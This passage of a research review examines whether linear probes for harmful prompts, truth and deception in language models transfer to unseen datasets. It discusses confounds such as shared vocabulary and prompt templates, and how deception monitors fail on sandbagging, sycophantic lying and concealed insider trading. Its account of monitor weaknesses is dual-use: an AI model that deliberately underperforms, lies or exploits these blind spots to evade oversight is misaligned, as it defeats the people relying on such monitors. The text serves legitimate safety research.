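2. It rephrased these harmless questions so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns.

Before these changes, the probes were at least 98.6% accurate. The table shows the share of altered questions they still flagged as harmful, which should be zero.

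| Model | Collection | Harmless words, same structure | Harmless words, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The high figures after the first step are strong evidence that sentence structure matters, because these questions no longer asked for anything harmful. But many were probably close copies of prompts in the training data, so the probes may have been matching particular sentences as well as a general style.

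The last column is weaker evidence because a probe that classifies most unfamiliar text as harmless would also get the rephrased questions right. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have shown whether the probes could still detect them.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of single words, using the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

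When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models did much better than the probes, with accuracy between 96.5% and 100% on four collections. So the models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least on these well-known collections, but the probes had not learned to use that distinction. A probe's failure on a new source is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

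Templates create a similar problem for classifiers that read the text directly. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types left out of training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

### Transfer that rests on shared vocabulary

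Holding out a collection removes only the shortcuts specific to that collection. If harmful prompts in every collection use the same words, a probe that detects those words will still pass the test.

In *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026), probes transferred almost perfectly between datasets, but their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Leave-one-source-out validation would not have revealed the probes' dependence on those words.

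A probe with no information left would score 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranks nearly all the harmful prompts below the harmless ones, so the altered prompts must still differ systematically. Deleting words may itself have introduced differences that reversed the probe's ranking. The result shows that the probe depended on the vocabulary, but not that the model's representation contains nothing else.

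A cleaner test pairs harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that standard probes did poorly on such pairs and that training on matched pairs helped considerably in a small pilot study.

Tsatsos (2026) obtained better results with matched prompts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The training data was the full XSTest set, in which safe and unsafe questions contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos divided it into eight groups and tested on one at a time, so both classes were always present and most of the alarming words in the test group had not appeared in training. Probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text.

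That advantage shrank on prompts from an independent source, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. Li, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Safety Probes*, 2026) found a larger advantage on an external source, with AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886 for the probes and 0.607 for word counts. Probes can therefore use more than vocabulary to classify prompts from a new collection, though how much more varies between collections.

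Tsatsos also measured how the probes would perform as filters. On OR-Bench, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions from another collection. A test set with only ordinary instructions in its harmless half would have hidden most of these false alarms. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

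## Truth and deception probes tested on unseen datasets

A truth probe predicts whether a language model treats a statement as true, and a deception probe predicts whether the model is trying to mislead someone. Both are supposed to detect a state inside the model, which matters most when a lie looks as plausible as an honest answer. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on readouts of a model's internal activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

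Nobody can observe a model's intentions directly, so researchers train these probes on datasets in which they have arranged for a model to lie. A probe can then learn to detect something else that separates the lies from the honest replies, such as the prompt, the topic or the writer. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report a clear example in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Their detector used only text to identify sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. It caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% when a single model had written both the honest and the deceptive text. It could also tell two models apart when both were honest, a control similar to the random label Carlson and colleagues gave each mouse.

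### Apollo's probes and a test on smaller models

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how one kind of Apollo probe works:

1. The researchers insert a simple factual statement as the model's reply.
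2. They put one of two instructions before it, telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person.
3. They record the model's activations at every token of the reply except the last five, to stop the probe from learning whether the completed statement is true.
4. They train a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received.

The reply is the same in both versions, so a probe cannot infer the label from its wording. But each instruction always has the same label, so the probe could learn to recognise the instruction instead.

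Apollo's scores on other datasets suggest that the probes learned more than that. They distinguished honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in scenarios that included sandbagging and concealing insider trading. For a probe trained on simple facts, these datasets were unseen.

In August 2026, one researcher ran a different test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe on each of three Apollo datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset. The average was 0.468 across the 30 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset.

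Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually scored deceptive replies lower than honest ones. These five results lower the average, but the other 25 still average only 0.52.

One person ran these tests on small models, using replies all written by Apollo's 70-billion-parameter model. A small model reading another model's lie may have no intention to deceive, so its activations may contain none for a probe to detect. The results therefore don't contradict Apollo's scores for the larger model.

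Using text the model did not write is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Natarajan and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write its own replies and trained a probe with Apollo's original pair of instructions. The probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging and averaged 0.689 across ten datasets. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

### How stable the reversal is

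The reversal depends heavily on how the researcher builds the probe. The replication's author showed this in a follow-up, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, by averaging activations over only the last four tokens of each reply instead of all of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, but used a later layer. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

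| Model | Layer | Tokens averaged | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% of the way through | whole reply | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% of the way through | last four | 0.577 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5% of the way through | whole reply | 0.157 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | nearly halfway through | whole reply | 0.606 |

The last two rows also differ in how the researchers scaled the activations and fitted the probe, so the layer may not account for all of the change. None of these probes scored well enough to be a useful detector. But a reversal that disappears with a different layer or set of tokens can't show that the model represents the two kinds of deception as opposites.

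The follow-up also tested whether the format of the replies caused the reversal. The role-play replies are free dialogue, while the sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions. Replacing each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer raised the whole-reply score from 0.221 to 0.428, but lowered the four-token score from 0.577 to 0.385. The replacement also removed the model's reasoning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of format.

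The sandbagging data had a more familiar problem in that the source of a question nearly determined whether the reply was labeled honest or deceptive. The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons. Only 21 of the deceptive replies answered MMLU questions, and only 29 of the honest ones answered WMDP questions. Guessing the label from the source alone would be right for 862 of 912 examples (94.5%), with an AUROC of 0.946.

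That may be why even the 1-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.99 when the researcher trained and tested probes on sandbagging. The follow-up did not establish whether the probes use this cue.

### Which kinds of truth transfer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more systematically on Llama-3.3-70B. It used true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one type did well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

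The pattern did not hold for two further datasets, on which probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55. In the first, the model abandons its own answer to a science or mathematics question because a user with impressive credentials prefers another. Ying and colleagues call this sycophantic lying. In the second, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements. A probe trained on the second dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types.

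The definition of a lie probably explains much of that reversal. In the second dataset, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie because it violates the user's expectation. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would therefore rank every example the wrong way round, even though it could recognise false statements.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that some directions work for all kinds of truth and others for only a few. To find the narrower directions, they removed the general ones with INLP and trained new probes on what remained. These probes still worked on their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

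### What failed transfer leaves open

A probe can fail on a new dataset even if some direction works on both datasets. In this invented example, the first coordinate encodes truth and the second encodes a cue such as the style of the reply. The cue correlates positively with truth in dataset A and negatively in dataset B.

| Dataset | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
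| B | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

Suppose the probe uses the difference between the average true and average false vectors. Trained on A, it weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to 3. On B, it scores true statements 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8 and false ones 8, so its AUROC is 0. The first coordinate alone would separate true from false statements perfectly in both datasets. A probe trained on A and B together uses that coordinate, because the cue averages out.

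Success after joint training is also ambiguous. Suppose dataset C encodes truth only in the first coordinate, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and D only in the second, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on C gives every statement in D a score of 0. A probe trained on both weights the coordinates equally and classifies both datasets perfectly, but it does so by adding together two directions that have nothing in common.

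Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be sums of this kind. They found some support for this when they added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. On average, the narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and the general direction slightly reduced it. But many of the narrow directions came from factual datasets, which may be why they did better on factual questions.

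The joint probe could also have learned a cue common to several datasets, such as whether a statement complies with the prompt. A false statement doesn't comply when the user asks for a fact, and neither does a true statement when the prompt asks for dishonesty. A probe that detects compliance would match the labels in both cases, but it couldn't explain the result for sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest versions.

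A joint probe therefore needs a test on a dataset left out of the joint training. In the invented example, a probe trained on A and B would work on any new dataset that encodes truth in the first coordinate, but one trained on C and D would fail on a dataset that encodes it in a third coordinate. Ying and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Such transfer is better evidence for a shared direction than success on the training datasets.

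### Measuring agreement between directions

Comparing the probes' weights might show whether the directions for truth differ between datasets, but cosine similarity, the usual measure, is misleading here. It was close to zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The model's vectors have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 200 of them, so most of the weights can differ without affecting the probes' scores.

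Ying and colleagues instead weighted the comparison by how much the test data vary in each direction. For probes with weights *a* and *b*, and test data with covariance matrix *Σ*, their measure is

similarity = *a*ᵀ*Σb* / √(*a*ᵀ*Σa* × *b*ᵀ*Σb*)

This explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If *b* was trained on the test dataset and ranks it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow *b*'s must also rank it well. The 98% therefore partly follows from how the measure is defined. Like the direction-consistency measure for brain scans, the measure requires labels from the test dataset, so it describes a failure to transfer without showing what caused it.

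Yoo and Skapars looked for a shared direction by restricting which parts of the activations a probe could use. They reduced the role-play activations to 100 principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most. They then added components one at a time, training a probe on role-play labels at each step and keeping the component that most improved the score on the other dataset. With about 14 components, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. With about 15, it rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on replies that conceal insider trading.

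Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but their search could succeed without one. Even if the role-play labels were random, about half the components would point in the right direction for sandbagging by chance, and the search could select those. Yoo and Skapars measured the scores on target examples that the search had not used, but these components would work on those examples too. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

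Their other method avoids the problem because it never uses the target labels. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the difference, and rated how well that difference would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on concealed insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. So the full probe was using components that lowered its score on new data, at least for insider trading. The sandbagging result is hard to interpret because a higher score may just mean the probe is better at recognising dangerous topics.

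### Datasets that set truth against a confound

A probe can transfer well between datasets because they share a shortcut, as with harmful prompts that share vocabulary. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B transferred between three subject areas with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six directions. But all three areas used the same template for lies, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

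Reversing the shortcut gives a stronger test. Suppose a probe's score for an example is

score = *p* × truth + *q* × cue

with truth and cue each equal to 1 or −1. If the cue matches truth in the new dataset, the score separates true from false by 2(*p* + *q*), so the probe can pass with *p* = 0. If the cue opposes truth, the separation is 2(*p* − *q*), and the probe passes only if truth has more weight than the cue. An AUROC below 0.5 then shows that the cue outweighs truth, though *p* may still be positive.

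von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets in which truth opposes a suspected cue:

- **Likelihood.** A series of earlier rounds rewards wrong answers, until the model is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with the character.
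- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum in a particular kind of bracket. The correct number appears in the wrong brackets, and an incorrect number appears in the right ones.

They also asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The persona's prompt alone reveals which answers are false, so it works as a source shortcut. To remove it, they placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt. Here are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with each probe identified by its training data:

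| Training data | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
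| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus answers that defy instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The older probes look about equally good in the first column, but their scores diverge when both answers follow the same prompt, and two fall below chance. Inserting text that the model would not have written in that context isn't enough to explain the drop, because the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead.

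All five older probes in the table fail the compliance test. The test uses only arithmetic and brackets, so it is narrow, and a reply in the wrong brackets is in a sense a wrong reply. Even so, a probe that detected only falsehood would ignore the brackets.

The last row is the team's own probe. Its training data include questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, with the correct answer still labelled honest. For these questions, the correct answer is less compliant and less likely than the wrong one, so perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are expected. The persona results are more informative because the training data included no personas, but placing both answers under one prompt also sets truth against compliance and likelihood.

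A probe that passes tests opposing a few known cues may still rely on others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but 0.171 when both answers had the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take the low score as a sign of further confounds, but it could also reflect a disagreement about what lying is. They define a lie as contradicting what the ordinary assistant believes, whereas by the persona's standards, a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie when the user has asked for dishonesty, so a probe that tracks only truth is unlikely to satisfy both papers' definitions.

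### More training data or more specialised probes

Changes in writing style also provide evidence that probes learn superficial features. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data but did much worse when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUROC on new styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. The models therefore still contained enough information to detect the lies, but the original probes had learned to use it too narrowly.

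Kumar attributes the probes' failure to transfer between domains to the geometry of the representations, not to a poor choice of layer. A single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more dimensions recovered the signal. It is therefore risky to use a single probe direction to judge whether a model represents deception.

Deception probes may generalise especially poorly. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, by Kirch and colleagues, examines how training on text the model did not write affects probes for eight kinds of behaviour. Deception probes lost the most AUROC when the data came from a different domain.

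Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception takes different forms, so no single probe will catch every kind. They trained 2,000 probes in Apollo's style and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Training with Apollo's instructions gave an average score of 0.689 across ten datasets. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

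Some of that last gain is luck, because the researchers used the test scores to pick the best of 23 probes. The largest gains are harder to attribute to luck. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697 on a dataset of prompts that push models to contradict facts they have learned. Tests on synthetic data also suggest that specialised probes often help when the researcher knows the kind of deception in advance.

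Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the size of a deception probe and the number of model layers it could read. A larger probe did better on kinds of lie absent from training, but access to more layers did not always help.

### Telling the explanations apart

Leave-one-dataset-out validation gives a low score whether the probe learned a source shortcut, the datasets define the concept differently, or the directions for the concept disagree. These tests could distinguish the three explanations:

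| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Source shortcut | Break the link between cue and label in the training data, then retrain | The score on the new dataset rises |
| Different concepts | Relabel the new dataset using the training data's definition, without retraining | The score rises |
| Disagreeing directions | Match the definitions and balance the cues in both datasets, then train a probe on each | Each probe works on its own dataset but not on the other |

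Relabelling should come first, because it needs no new probe and a difference in definitions could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in directions. A real difference in directions is the hardest explanation to establish, since an unnoticed cue in either dataset would produce the same result.

Von Klinski and colleagues came closest to running the test for a shortcut. They kept the two original topics in a probe's training data but added answers that defy instructions, and the probe's score with the persona's prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.975. Compliance or likelihood must therefore have caused some of the earlier errors.

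The best evidence that truth directions differ between datasets comes from comparing models before and after chat training. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. This suggests that chat training made the directions less similar. But the study did not balance cues in both datasets, so a shortcut that became stronger during chat training could produce the same drop.

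Nobody has yet distinguished between the explanations for the transfer from role-play to sandbagging. The 50 replies that break the link between topic and label are a first check, because a probe that responds to the topic would rank them in the wrong order. But with 21 deceptive and 29 honest examples, a chance-level AUROC has a 95% margin of about ±0.16. A proper test needs new sandbagging data, all in the same format, in which the model answers both general and dangerous questions, sometimes honestly and sometimes badly on purpose.
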